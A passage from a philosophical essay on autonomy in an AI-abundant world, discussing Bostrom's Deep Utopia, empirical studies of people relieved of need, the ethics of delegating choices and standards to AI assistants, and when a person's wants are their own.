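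A greater difficulty for artificial purpose is who would choose the goals. Hammerton notes that in Bostrom's utopia AI could design engaging challenges for people. Someone who spent her days on these would have plenty of purpose and exert herself fully, but the AI would have chosen her goals. Though better off than a passive consumer of bliss, she might exercise no more judgement about what to pursue.

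Bostrom also expects people to have some purposes that they don't need to invent for themselves. Suppose Ana cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do something herself. A machine can't do it for her, because then Ben would not get what he wants. Bostrom thinks subtler versions of this are common, as when people keep up a tradition that would lapse if robots performed the rituals. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a couple who might be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote a speech for their wedding, however good the speech was.

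These examples are the most convincing of Bostrom's replies, because they leave people with something to do that matters to someone else. They also resemble the choice of a partner, where people care who does the choosing. But they apply only as long as people keep wanting things from one another. Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grew up with charming AI companions would see the preference for human company as a hang-up of older people.

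He adds that urgent needs may now hide many "quiet values", as daylight hides the stars. His examples include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. If he is right, people free from need would have more to weigh up than they do today. But they would first have to notice these values, which takes the kind of judgement that, according to the five premises, they would be losing.

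Bostrom's last reply concerns meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are redundant could not meet that standard. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why this would not be enough. He then offers his own theory, on which a person's life can be meaningful even if she produces nothing good.

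Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion valuable but incomplete. Bostrom suggests that intense and beautiful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but he never says how to weigh one against the other. Without an account of how different goods combine in a whole life, nobody can tell whether the experiences would be enough to make up for the loss. Bostrom also shows that at least one plausible theory of meaning allows for meaningful lives in utopia, but Hammerton objects that he does not systematically defend that theory against its rivals.

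The criticism is fair, although Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he had not written the book to defend a thesis. Without the weighing, *Deep Utopia* cannot settle premise 4 in either direction. Even with it, part of the premise would remain open, because the book's replies mostly concern purpose and meaning, and the nun may have plenty of both even though her superior runs her life.

The reviewer for Bayesian Investor argues that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, so Bostrom may be trying to preserve something that only certain societies prize. The reviewer thinks this argument is stronger than Bostrom's main ones. It weakens the claim that everyone needs a purpose, but it does not show that people can do without judgement, because letting go of one's ambitions is a substantial decision about what is worth wanting.

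Bostrom mentions in passing the idea of setting aside zones where the machines do not help, and this is the Astral Codex Ten reviewer's favorite of his ideas. A climber there could die, and the reviewer asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. The reviewer also asks whether the law should allow zones with no means of rescue. Having more goods would not settle either question, which is why the reviewer suggests politics as a source of meaning that Bostrom neglects.

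### Doing something and having the experience of doing it

A hedonist would say that if people in a post-instrumental world feel fulfilled, they have lost nothing. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard argument against that view. Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person would like, such as writing a great novel, while she floats in a tank without knowing it. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain sort of person and to be in touch with reality.

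Later experiments suggest that people refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. In "If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?" (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He asked small groups of students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, then asked whether they would like to leave. Of those told nothing about the life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay. Of those told that they would be prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent did. Those told that they would be rich artists in Monaco split evenly.

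Dan Weijers (2014), in "Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!", found that 84 per cent of his participants rejected a version of Nozick's offer of life in an experience machine. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in such a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. Opinion divided roughly evenly.

These results undermine Nozick's assumption that nearly everyone would refuse the machine on reflection, but they do not show that hedonism is right. If attachment to the status quo fully explained the results, people who thought they were already in the machine should be about as keen to stay in as others are to stay out. In De Brigard's neutral version, fewer than half wanted to stay, even though they had good reason to expect that leaving would mean losing their familiar life. The comparison is rough because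 the samples were small and the stories differed, but it suggests that many people value reality to some degree and will give it up for enough comfort.

The same bias may affect how readers respond to Klein's red button, which would give Americans a life of ease in exchange for control. Readers who would refuse to press it might also refuse to give up that ease if they had grown up with it.

The experience machine is an imperfect model of abundance, because machines that cure diseases and build houses produce real cures and real houses. Nozick briefly considers a much closer model, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result a person would have produced herself. He finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

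Suppose a novelist presses a button on the result machine and it produces the book she would have written, word for word. The experience machine then gives her the pleasure of writing it. She now has the book and the experience, and readers have the book. If something is still missing, it must be that she did not write it.

Reversing the story also tests for attachment to the status quo. In this version, the novelist learns at sixty that a machine wrote all her books and gave her the memories of writing them. Most people would still expect her to be dismayed, though she has lost nothing she had the day before. The case is not decisive, because her dismay could be partly about the deception. But it makes it more likely that people have reasons other than habit for caring about doing things themselves, and that a life can fit someone's deep commitments and still lack something if she had no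 part in bringing it about.

### Evidence from people relieved of need

Lotteries provide some evidence of how people behave when they no longer have to worry about money, because chance determines who gets rich. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in "The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply", linked a large sample of Swedish lottery players to official records of their earnings. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or about 11,000 kronor for a prize of a million kronor. The drop came at once, lasted for years and was similar for men and women and across levels of education.

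In "Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being", Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 of these lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. Satisfaction with their finances seemed to explain much of this effect. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

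The studies count against the idea that relief from need ruins people. On average, lottery winners neither stopped working nor came to regret winning. But most prizes were too small to live on for life, and even the big winners still lived in a country where employers needed staff and friends went to work. They kept the exoskeleton that Bostrom describes. Everyone would lose it at once in a society where nobody's work is useful, and lottery studies can't show what would happen then.

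In a randomised trial, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 adults in Texas and Illinois 1,000 dollars a month without conditions for three years from late 2020, and gave a control group of 2,000 people 50 dollars a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, which the larger payment raised by about 40 per cent on average.

The July 2024 version of "The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income", by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, reports that recipients worked between 1.3 and 1.4 hours less a week than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Leisure increased more than any other use of their time. The researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, though younger recipients may have pursued more education. In a companion paper on health, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress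 and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

A supporter of real freedom can reasonably reply that some people want more leisure, and that the theory requires only that they have the choice, not that they use it ambitiously. The trial gives little support to the stronger hope that people with more money will soon set out on new kinds of lives. But it was not a fair test of that hope, because a thousand dollars a month reduces scarcity without coming close to ending it. Recipients still had to pay rent, they knew the money would stop after three years, and the trial began during a pandemic.

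Unlike the lottery studies and the trial, a 1976 experiment by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin varied how much people decided for themselves. It involved 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home, where staff already met most of their material needs. In a talk on one floor, the administrator stressed that residents were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two nights to watch a film. On another floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for them. Those residents received a plant that the nurses watered, and staff told them which night to watch the film.

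Three weeks later, ratings by the residents, nurses and an interviewer indicated that 93 per cent of the group with more responsibility had improved overall, against 21 per cent of the comparison group. In an 18-month follow-up published in 1977, Rodin and Langer reported that 15 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second had died. They initially described this difference as highly significant. According to a correction published in 1978, they had miscalculated the test, and the difference was only marginally significant, with a 5 to 10 per cent probability of one so large arising by chance, and should be interpreted more cautiously.

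Popular accounts often cite the deaths and omit the correction. The difference was 7 deaths among 47 residents against 13 among 44, which is far too small to show that choosing prolongs life. The earlier ratings are stronger evidence, but Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so any other difference between the floors, such as a cheerful nurse, could account for part of the result. The talk and the plant gave residents responsibility as well as choice, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

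Of these studies, the nursing-home experiment comes closest to the situation in the five premises, because other people met the residents' needs and made their small decisions. If its early results are right, having some responsibility can be good for people even when very little depends on what they choose. But the residents were frail and had already lost much control over their lives. The staff also made the same arrangements for everyone on the comparison floor, without trying to work out which film night each resident would have preferred. The experiment therefore does not show whether residents would have done just as well if someone who knew their tastes had chosen for them.

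## Whether handing choices to a better chooser is a loss

People with a very good AI system would have to compete with something that could choose better for them individually, which no resident of the Connecticut nursing home had to do. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes this as a catch-22, in which people either let the system decide and live better, or insist on their freedom and accept worse results. This assumes that people lose freedom by following the better chooser, which some philosophers deny. Whether handing over a choice is a loss depends largely on what kind of choice it is.

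### Means, aims and standards

Nadia, a hospital pharmacist, has a year's leave and enough savings to live on. She wants to be in Lisbon by Friday and lets an AI assistant pick the flight. She has already decided where to go, so she is delegating a choice of means.

In Lisbon she can't decide whether to spend the rest of the year travelling or studying botany, so she lets the assistant decide. She has now delegated an aim. The assistant can still base that choice on her values, since she cares more about learning and old friends than about comfort. Later she wonders whether she ought to care about those things so much. She asks the assistant what she should count as a good life, and adopts its answer. She has then delegated the standards she would have used to judge both the flight and the year.

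The levels can overlap, since a botany course may be a means to a new career. But Nadia can tell whether her delegate is any good more easily at some levels than at others. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "litmus test" for a sign of success that a non-expert can recognise. Someone who can't throw an axe can still see whether it hits the target, and people who can't follow aeronautical engineering know that planes seldom fall out of the sky.

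Nadia can easily check whether the assistant chose a good flight. Checking its choice of aims is slower and only partly possible. After a year of botany she can ask herself whether she is glad she did it, but she will never see how the year of travel would have gone. If she also adopts the assistant's standards, she may have no way to check them, because she would need an idea of a good life to judge them by, and the only one she now has is the assistant's.

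Nguyen also separates direct autonomy, in which people understand the reasons for their beliefs, from delegational autonomy, in which they work out for themselves whom to trust. Nobody can have much direct autonomy in a world full of specialists, so he treats well-placed trust as an achievement and contrasts it with servility. Nadia can have plenty of delegational autonomy over flights, but she would have very little over standards because she would have almost nothing to base her trust on.

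### The case for outsourcing a life

Mikhail Valdman's "Outsourcing Self-Government" (*Ethics*, 2010) denies that governing one's own life has value in itself. In outline, the case for outsourcing has four premises. First, people lose nothing that matters when they let someone better qualified do their tax return. Second, deciding how to live is the same kind of task, since it consists of working out which option best serves what a person cares about. Third, a delegate could do this better than the person herself, while using her values and remaining answerable to her. Fourth, if deciding for oneself has any value beyond its results, the delegate would supply that too. If all four are true, a person who let such a delegate run her life would lose nothing of value.

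The comparison with tax returns is the easiest premise to attack. An accountant works to a standard that exists before he starts, but people's values are often unfinished. Nadia's love of learning and of old friends may not favour either botany or travel. A delegate would then have to choose some other way, perhaps by tossing a coin, whereas Nadia might commit herself to botany and become someone who cares about plants. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that people can create reasons for an option by committing to it. If she is right, there is no answer for a delegate to find before the person has chosen. This objection does not apply to every choice of aims, because some people's values clearly favour one option.

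The premise that deciding has no further value needs its own defence. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* defends it by attacking arguments, like Enoch's about letting his mother pick his partner, that treat people's refusal of a better chooser as a sign that they value choosing for its own sake. The paper describes a woman who has failed to find a suitable partner or a tolerable job. She knows that people are more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts choose for them, but she turns the experts down. After two divorces and years of miserable work, she takes to drink. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she replies that at least she brought about the disaster herself. Anyone would take this as a bitter joke, which suggests that her autonomy by itself is worth nothing to her.

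The story is effective against the view that making one's own choices improves a life however it turns out. It is weaker against Enoch's view that full autonomy requires a person to live by her commitments because the decision was hers. The woman wanted a good marriage and satisfying work and got neither, so her choices never produced the link Enoch values between a person's decisions and a life that fits her commitments. Her case therefore cannot show that this link is worthless. A better test would compare a woman who chose for herself and did fairly well with one who did slightly better because experts chose for her.

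*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* considers a very similar case. The second woman it describes likes her fiancé and her career, and experts could improve a little on both. The paper grants that she might refuse their help, but attributes this to her attachment to the man and the job, or to doubt that strangers could know her well enough. Both explanations are plausible, and they also show why it is hard to learn anything from imaginary experts: people asked to suppose that somebody chooses better may still doubt it.

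### What people pay to keep a decision

The laboratory experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) largely avoids this doubt. One participant had the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, which determined its chance of success. She could keep this right or pass it to a partner, and she stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner to pass it on. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

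The researchers then turned the two situations into lotteries with the same prizes and odds, and measured how much each participant valued them when there was nothing left to decide. Participants who cared only about the money should have valued both lotteries equally, but a large majority put a higher value on the one that matched giving up control. They had therefore demanded better prospects before giving up the decision than the money alone would justify, and the difference in value measures what they paid to keep it.

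Distrust of the partner's competence can't easily explain this, because participants set the partner's minimum effort themselves and knew the odds. The result is good evidence that many people want to keep decisions for reasons other than expected gain, but not that they are right to. Participants may also have disliked another person having power over their earnings, a feeling they might not have about a machine. The decisions involved small sums of money in a laboratory, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much people would give up to choose their own career.

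### Which reasons for choosing survive a perfect delegate

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon distinguishes three reasons for wanting what happens to depend on one's own choice. The first is that choosing for oneself often gets better results. A diner orders for himself because he knows what he likes, though he has less reason to if he does not know the cuisine. The second is that a choice can express the person who makes it. A man choosing an anniversary present for his wife wants it to reflect his feelings for her, so he would not leave the choice to a professional shopper with better taste. The third is that adults in many societies normally choose their own jobs and partners, so someone who was refused these choices would seem to have been judged incompetent.

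A perfect delegate, by definition, removes the reason to choose for oneself that is based on results. It also weakens the reason based on competence. Scanlon is concerned with people whom others prevent from choosing, and Nadia does not insult herself by using an assistant any more than a minister does by employing a speechwriter. If everyone delegated, doing so would not mark anyone out as less competent. A society could still demean some of its members by requiring only them to delegate.

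Choosing for oneself still has value as a form of expression, but how much depends on the choice. Nadia's seat on the plane expresses nothing about her, so she loses nothing by letting the assistant choose it. How she spends a free year expresses a good deal. If the assistant picks botany because she loves learning, the year still reflects something about her, just as the present might reflect the husband's feelings if he told the shopper exactly what his wife meant to him. Most people would think he had still missed part of the point of giving a present.

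Delegating standards undermines expression more thoroughly than delegating aims does. Suppose Nadia adopts the assistant's view that achievement matters more than friendship, but makes all her other choices herself. Each of those choices will now express a view she took from the assistant. She makes more decisions than someone who delegates aims, but fewer of them reveal anything that came from her.

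### Following advice and obeying a will

Some people object to delegation because it seems to put another party in charge. Michael Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* gives a careful account of when it does. His main case is Thomas Hill's example of a wife who gladly serves her husband. Garnett thinks she is less autonomous because she treats the mere fact that he wants something, whatever it is, as a weighty reason to do it. A robbery victim has the same sort of reason to do whatever the robber wants, but that reason comes from a threat.

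Deferring to an expert is different. Garnett imagines that his doctor recommends one medicine and is then called away, leaving an email open on her screen. The email reveals that she has a vendetta against him, recommended the medicine to harm him, and thinks another would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he should take the other one. He is deferring to her judgement about his health, not to her wishes.

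On this account, Nadia is not under the assistant's rule when she takes the flight it considers best, but she would be if she took a worse flight because the assistant's maker wanted her to. Garnett's account identifies only one way of losing autonomy, so he does not claim that following someone's judgement is always harmless. The account does explain why a delegate that serves its user well differs morally from a considerate master such as Walter's, even if their decisions are equally good.

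*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* goes further and argues that people keep their autonomy whenever they freely choose to delegate. A patient who agrees to surgery remains autonomous even though she chooses none of the surgeon's movements. Someone who delegates may even become more autonomous by getting more of what she wants.

Garnett gives a reason for caution with the example of a woman who has always dreamed of military service. She enlists freely and must then obey orders on pain of death. She has autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy, because her decision to enlist doesn't make each order her own decision. Garnett therefore distinguishes autonomy in choosing a way of life from autonomy within it, and argues that people need both to author their own lives. A surgical patient gives up little of either, because she sets the aim and the operation ends.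 Someone who delegates the choice of her aims for forty years gives up much more, even if she never obeys anybody's will.

### Moral verdicts from someone else

Asking another person what is right seems worse than asking a doctor what medicine to take. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) begins with Google Morals, an app imagined by the philosopher Robert Howell that gives the correct answer when a user types in a moral question, such as whether to eat steak. Howell felt that something was wrong with relying on it, though he would happily look up a fact about physics.

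One explanation is that a moral answer without its reasons lacks what people most need, which is an understanding of why it is right. Alison Hills's "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) describes Eleanor, who stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and accepts a reliable friend's word that it is. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She can't explain it to anyone or work out whether the same reasons apply to wearing leather shoes, and when she avoids meat, she isn't responding to whatever makes eating it wrong. By contrast, a patient who takes the right pill recovers just as well without understanding its chemistry.

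Nguyen reports a more practical reason from Philip Nickel. Someone who gets a bare instruction from a moral guru cannot adjust it when circumstances change. This is a good objection to relying on a guru who is hard to reach, but it is weak against an AI assistant on the user's phone, which can give a new instruction whenever the situation changes.

Defenders of moral deference have strong cases too. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Karen Jones describes Peter, who lives in a shared house that is choosing new members. The women in the house object that some applicants are sexist. Peter can't see it, but he has reason to think the women are better at noticing sexism than he is. He would be wrong to keep voting for these applicants until he understood the objection himself, and other people would suffer if he did.

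Enoch generalises the point in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). A person who could reduce her risk of wronging others by relying on a better judge, but refuses so that she can develop her own moral understanding, makes those others bear the risk. That seems self-indulgent when, for example, she is voting on whether to go to war. The argument is convincing for any single decision with serious consequences for others. It is much weaker when Nadia is choosing how to spend her own year, because she bears most of the risk herself.

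Covaci accepts that people may take some moral verdicts from others, but she objects to deferring repeatedly. Repeated deference replaces occasions for practical deliberation, or working out what to do, so people neither exercise nor develop their capacity for it. She holds that this capacity is valuable both for its results and in itself. The harm is "pro tanto", meaning that it counts against deferring but other considerations may outweigh it.

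Her account also implies that repeatedly asking someone else what would be good for one's own life, or which paintings are beautiful, can crowd out deliberation just as repeatedly asking moral questions can. It therefore fits delegation better than accounts that cover only moral questions, since most of what Nadia hands over doesn't concern anyone's rights.

One objection Covaci considers is that deliberation may itself lead a person to defer. Nadia could think hard about her assistant's record and reasonably decide to follow its advice. But she would then deliberate once instead of several hundred times. A better reply for a defender of deferring is that a person can defer about some matters and deliberate about others. Nadia could let the assistant make her pension decisions and still think carefully about how to treat her sister. How much practice a person needs to keep the capacity to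 deliberate is an empirical question.

Enoch and Covaci can both be right, because he defends single acts and she criticises a habit. Their views conflict for someone, such as a judge, whose decisions nearly all have serious effects on other people. If a system were reliably better at sentencing, Enoch's reasoning would favour following it in every case, and the judge would end up deciding none of them. On Covaci's account, the defendants' interests can outweigh the judge's loss of practice, and here they probably should.

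### Delegating standards to an ideal adviser

A defender of delegated standards can argue that the assistant could work out what Nadia herself would want if she knew enough, rather than impose a view of the good life on her. Peter Railton developed a theory of this kind in "Moral Realism" (1986). In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons perfectly. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on his theory clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

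The theory defines Lonnie's good as what Lonnie-Plus would want his ordinary self to want. It does not use what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because Lonnie-Plus already knows everything and has no use for, say, a course in first aid. If a machine could make the same calculation for Nadia, her standards would still come from her, though from a version of her that does not exist.

The theory is harder to apply to choices about how to live than to choices about what to drink. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argues that nobody could have the knowledge it requires. To compare lives fairly, Nadia-Plus would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of growing up in an Amish community is never having lived any other way, and Nadia-Plus can't experience that while she remembers several other lives. If she forgot each life before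 starting the next, she would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare them, and it is unclear what outlook she would judge them from. Sobel also suggests that someone with such advantages might see ordinary life as people now see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. A timid Nadia might respond differently to the same facts about mountaineering than a bold Nadia would. Learning everything would also change Nadia's character. The fully informed Nadia might be so unlike the actual Nadia that the actual Nadia would have no reason to regard her preferences as authoritative.

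These objections do not affect Lonnie much, because knowing about dehydration would hardly change who he is. They are serious for standards, because there may be many fully informed versions of Nadia who recommend different lives. To decide which version to consult, a delegate would need a view about which changes count as improvements, and that is a large part of what Nadia had asked it to work out.

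In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on what humanity as a whole would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend would hand him box B.

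Yudkowsky recognised that extrapolation becomes riskier as it moves away from such cases. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, "spread" for uncertainty about what the person would come to want, and "muddle" for conflict among the person's wishes. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. This is more cautious than obeying one idealised adviser, but it helps only if those wishes agree on something substantial. Fully informed people might all want to avoid famine and still disagree about whether achievement matters more than friendship.

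The extrapolated Nadia might also want the ordinary Nadia to work out her own standards, even if she makes mistakes. In that case a faithful delegate would refuse to choose for her. Nadia could not rule this out beforehand, so even someone who trusts ideal advisers completely should not assume that those advisers would want to be in charge.

Existing AI systems do not extrapolate anyone's ideal wishes. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), large language models carry values from their training and from companies' design decisions, and users who take the output for neutral information may adopt those values without realising it. The paper calls this "implicit value transmission" and warns that a few developers could nudge the values of whole populations. Nadia could therefore delegate part of her standards just by taking advice about botany from a system whose answers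 put careers first, even if she never asks what a good life is.

People have always taken their standards from others, usually parents and teachers. Garnett doubts that acquiring a bad value this way makes someone any less self-governing than acquiring a good one. The same should hold for values that come from software. The stronger worry is concentration. A child with strict parents can usually find other views from an aunt or in a novel, but that becomes less likely if most advice comes from a few companies. *The social consequences of AI delegation* rightly adds that AI advice must be compared with what people would otherwise have had. For some users, it introduces alternatives nobody around them would have mentioned.

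### Keeping the right to decide without using it

Most people who delegate to an assistant keep the right to overrule it. "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains why that right may mean little. A manager has formal authority if she is entitled to decide, but if her subordinate knows more and she generally approves what he recommends, he has real authority. Their model concerns firms, so applying it to AI is only an illustration.

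Call the person who holds the right to decide the principal. She can put effort into learning about her options, and her effort E is also her chance of finding out which is best. The best option is worth B to her, and the effort costs her g(E). If she learns nothing, she relies on the delegate, who is informed with probability e. The delegate then recommends the option it prefers, which is worth αB to her on average, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far its aims match hers. If neither of them is informed, she does nothing and gets nothing, because a blind choice would be too dangerous. Her expected gain is

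EB + (1 − E)αeB − g(E).

A little more effort raises her chance of getting B but lowers her chance of relying on the delegate, which was already worth αeB to her. The extra effort is therefore worth only the difference between the two. She does best by increasing her effort until its marginal cost, g′(E), equals that difference:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

Suppose B is 1 and effort costs E²/2, so g′(E) is E. Her best level of effort is then 1 − αe, which falls as the delegate gets better.

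| Quality of the delegate (αe) | Her effort (E) | Her expected gain | Part of the gain due to her own effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful delegate) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.001 |

With the best delegate in the table, she makes an informed decision herself in about one of every twenty choices and approves the delegate's recommendation in the rest. Nobody has taken away her right to choose, and she is better off than she would be with a worse delegate or none. She has also made no mistake, since the burden of any further effort would outweigh the benefit to her.

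In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the subordinate also decides how hard to work, and he works less if he expects the boss to do her own research and overrule him. A firm may therefore want busy managers who leave their staff alone. An AI assistant presumably does not reduce its effort when its user checks its work, so this reason for leaving it alone does not apply. The falling return on the user's own effort is still a reason to do so.

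In the model, the principal cares only about results and effort. Participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues evidently cared about something more, so real people would probably keep somewhat more of their decisions than shown in the table. But the participants wanted to keep the right to decide, which Nadia still has when she approves every recommendation without reading it.

### Taking the choice back

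*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* argues that a person who can withdraw her consent still controls the choices that others make for her. This is the most reassuring reply to worries about delegation, and it works well for booking flights. If Nadia misses two connections on trips booked for her, she can go back to booking her own flights the next day.

The reply assumes that the principal would know when to withdraw, and in the model she always knows how good her delegate is. But if the delegate's quality fell from 0.95 to 0.5 without her noticing, perhaps because her interests had changed, and she kept her effort at 0.05, her expected gain would drop to about 0.52. Returning to an effort of 0.5 would give her 0.625. She would also be slow to notice the decline, because she would look into only about five choices in a hundred well enough to compare the delegate's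 recommendation with her own.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal never gets worse at informing herself. If years of delegation made the same effort twice as burdensome, she would make even less effort while the delegate was good. If the delegate then deteriorated, her best response would be an effort of only 0.25, even if she noticed at once. That is half of what it would have been had she kept in practice. She would have the same right to withdraw the delegation, but would gain less from using it.

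Garnett points out that deference can be hidden even from the person who defers, because she finds independent reasons for whatever the other party wants. He suggests checking whether, over time, her choices respond to the full range of reasons or only to the other party's preferences. Something similar could happen with an assistant's advice. Nadia may sincerely say she chose botany for the plants, but if the assistant had recommended travel, she would have said she chose it for the people.

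By February she dislikes the course. The assistant may have chosen badly, or she may just be having a bad month, as anyone does when learning something difficult. The assistant advises her to carry on. She is free to ignore this advice, but to do so sensibly she has to judge how much her boredom matters and what else she would rather do, and she has not made a decision like that for years.

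## When a want is a person's own

Even if Nadia decides for herself whether to give up botany, her assistant may also have shaped the wants that guide her decision. This is not obviously a reason for her to worry, because everything people want has causes outside them. A man who loves cricket and hates snails might have had the opposite tastes if he had grown up in Burgundy. If an outside cause were enough to make a want somebody else's, people would have hardly any wants of their own beyond the desire to drink and sleep. Anyone who fears that AI systems will form people's wants therefore has to explain which influences make a want less a person's own.

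### Wants that production creates

Economists argued about this long before AI assistants existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that a rich country needs ever more goods because its people still want them. He argued that as a society grows richer, production creates more and more of the wants it satisfies. This happens passively, when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively, through advertising. He called this the dependence effect. If he was right, higher output does not necessarily make people better off, because they may also have more wants to satisfy.

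Galbraith imagines a man attacked each morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. We would have every reason to find him the goods, however odd. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase made them try harder, he might wonder whether to get rid of the demons instead of buying more goods.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most things if others did not produce them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody wanted literature before there was any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for it, yet few people conclude that novels are worthless. Hayek also thought that Keynes's division of needs into absolute and relative left out most of civilised life.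 People who read Jane Austen, for example, are usually not trying to survive or to impress anybody.

Galbraith writes that urgent wants must originate with the person who has them, which Hayek's example of literature refutes. But Galbraith's example of the demons supports a better argument, that if the same process creates a want and then satisfies it, the satisfaction alone does not show that anyone has gained. Hayek's reply does not refute this, because novels are valuable for more than satisfying a wish to read them. For instance, they help readers understand other people.

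Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what a consumer wants, because its rivals are trying to do the same and the example of other consumers influences her more than any producer does. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could do it. Hayek's argument was reasonable for advertising in 1961, but it is less reassuring about a personal assistant that stands between its user and every seller, and perhaps also selects which of her friends' news she sees. Users could still choose between rival assistants, but each user would probably learn about both products and other people through only one.

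### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about adaptive preferences, which change to fit the available options without the person noticing. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Walter, the contented servant, may also have an adaptive preference.

Adaptive preferences are rarer than they look. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who longs to compose great music, discovers that she lacks the talent and takes up philosophy instead. If she always ranked philosophy above law, and picks it now because music is out of the question, she is taking her second choice and her preferences have not adapted. They have adapted only if she has convinced herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a fox who leaves the grapes because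 the climb is dangerous has only decided the grapes aren't worth the risk. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because a person who has picked the best of several bad options will be worse off if an outsider takes that option away.

Elster thought that adaptation undermines autonomy but that "character planning" need not. In character planning, a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. Roughly, his test is that a want is not a person's own if it came to fit her options through a process that happened without her awareness.

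Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with the verdict but thinks Elster never identified the fault. The fault can't be that the process is causal, because character planning has causes too. Nor can it be just that the process is unconscious, since people seldom set out to become hungry and their wish for dinner is still their own. A third possibility is that low-level drives shaped the preference when the person's higher-order wishes should have. Colburn answers this with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her higher-order wish is the suspicious one, which is also a problem for Frankfurt's account of autonomy.

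### Hidden causes and unjust causes

Colburn proposes that the fault is covert influence, an influence on a want that works only while the person is unaware of it. On his account, a want is a person's own only if no covert influence explains it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience buy ice cream in the interval, thinking they just fancy some. If they learned what had happened, they would either find some other reason for eating it or disown the craving. The fox likewise cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

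This explains why Elster was suspicious of unconscious processes, and it does not rule out ordinary hunger. In a footnote, Colburn considers someone who has failed to change her own tastes and asks an expert in covert techniques to change them. He counts this as character planning, because her decision was conscious even if the methods were not. A woman who told her AI assistant to make her enjoy running, by any means, would be in the same position. This is awkward for delegation, because covert influence seems acceptable when the person has asked for it, but the condition as stated makes no such exception.

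Enoch holds that a want is less than fully a person's own if injustice towards that person shaped it in the appropriate way, unless they have since made it their own. His main example is a woman in a society that pressures wives to go hungry. She malnourishes herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and she wholeheartedly approves of doing so. She would pass Frankfurt's test because she has no inner conflict, and Enoch thinks she would pass Christman's too. The content of her want cannot be what makes it less her own, because a woman who made the same sacrifice out of pure love, where nobody expected it, might be acting autonomously.

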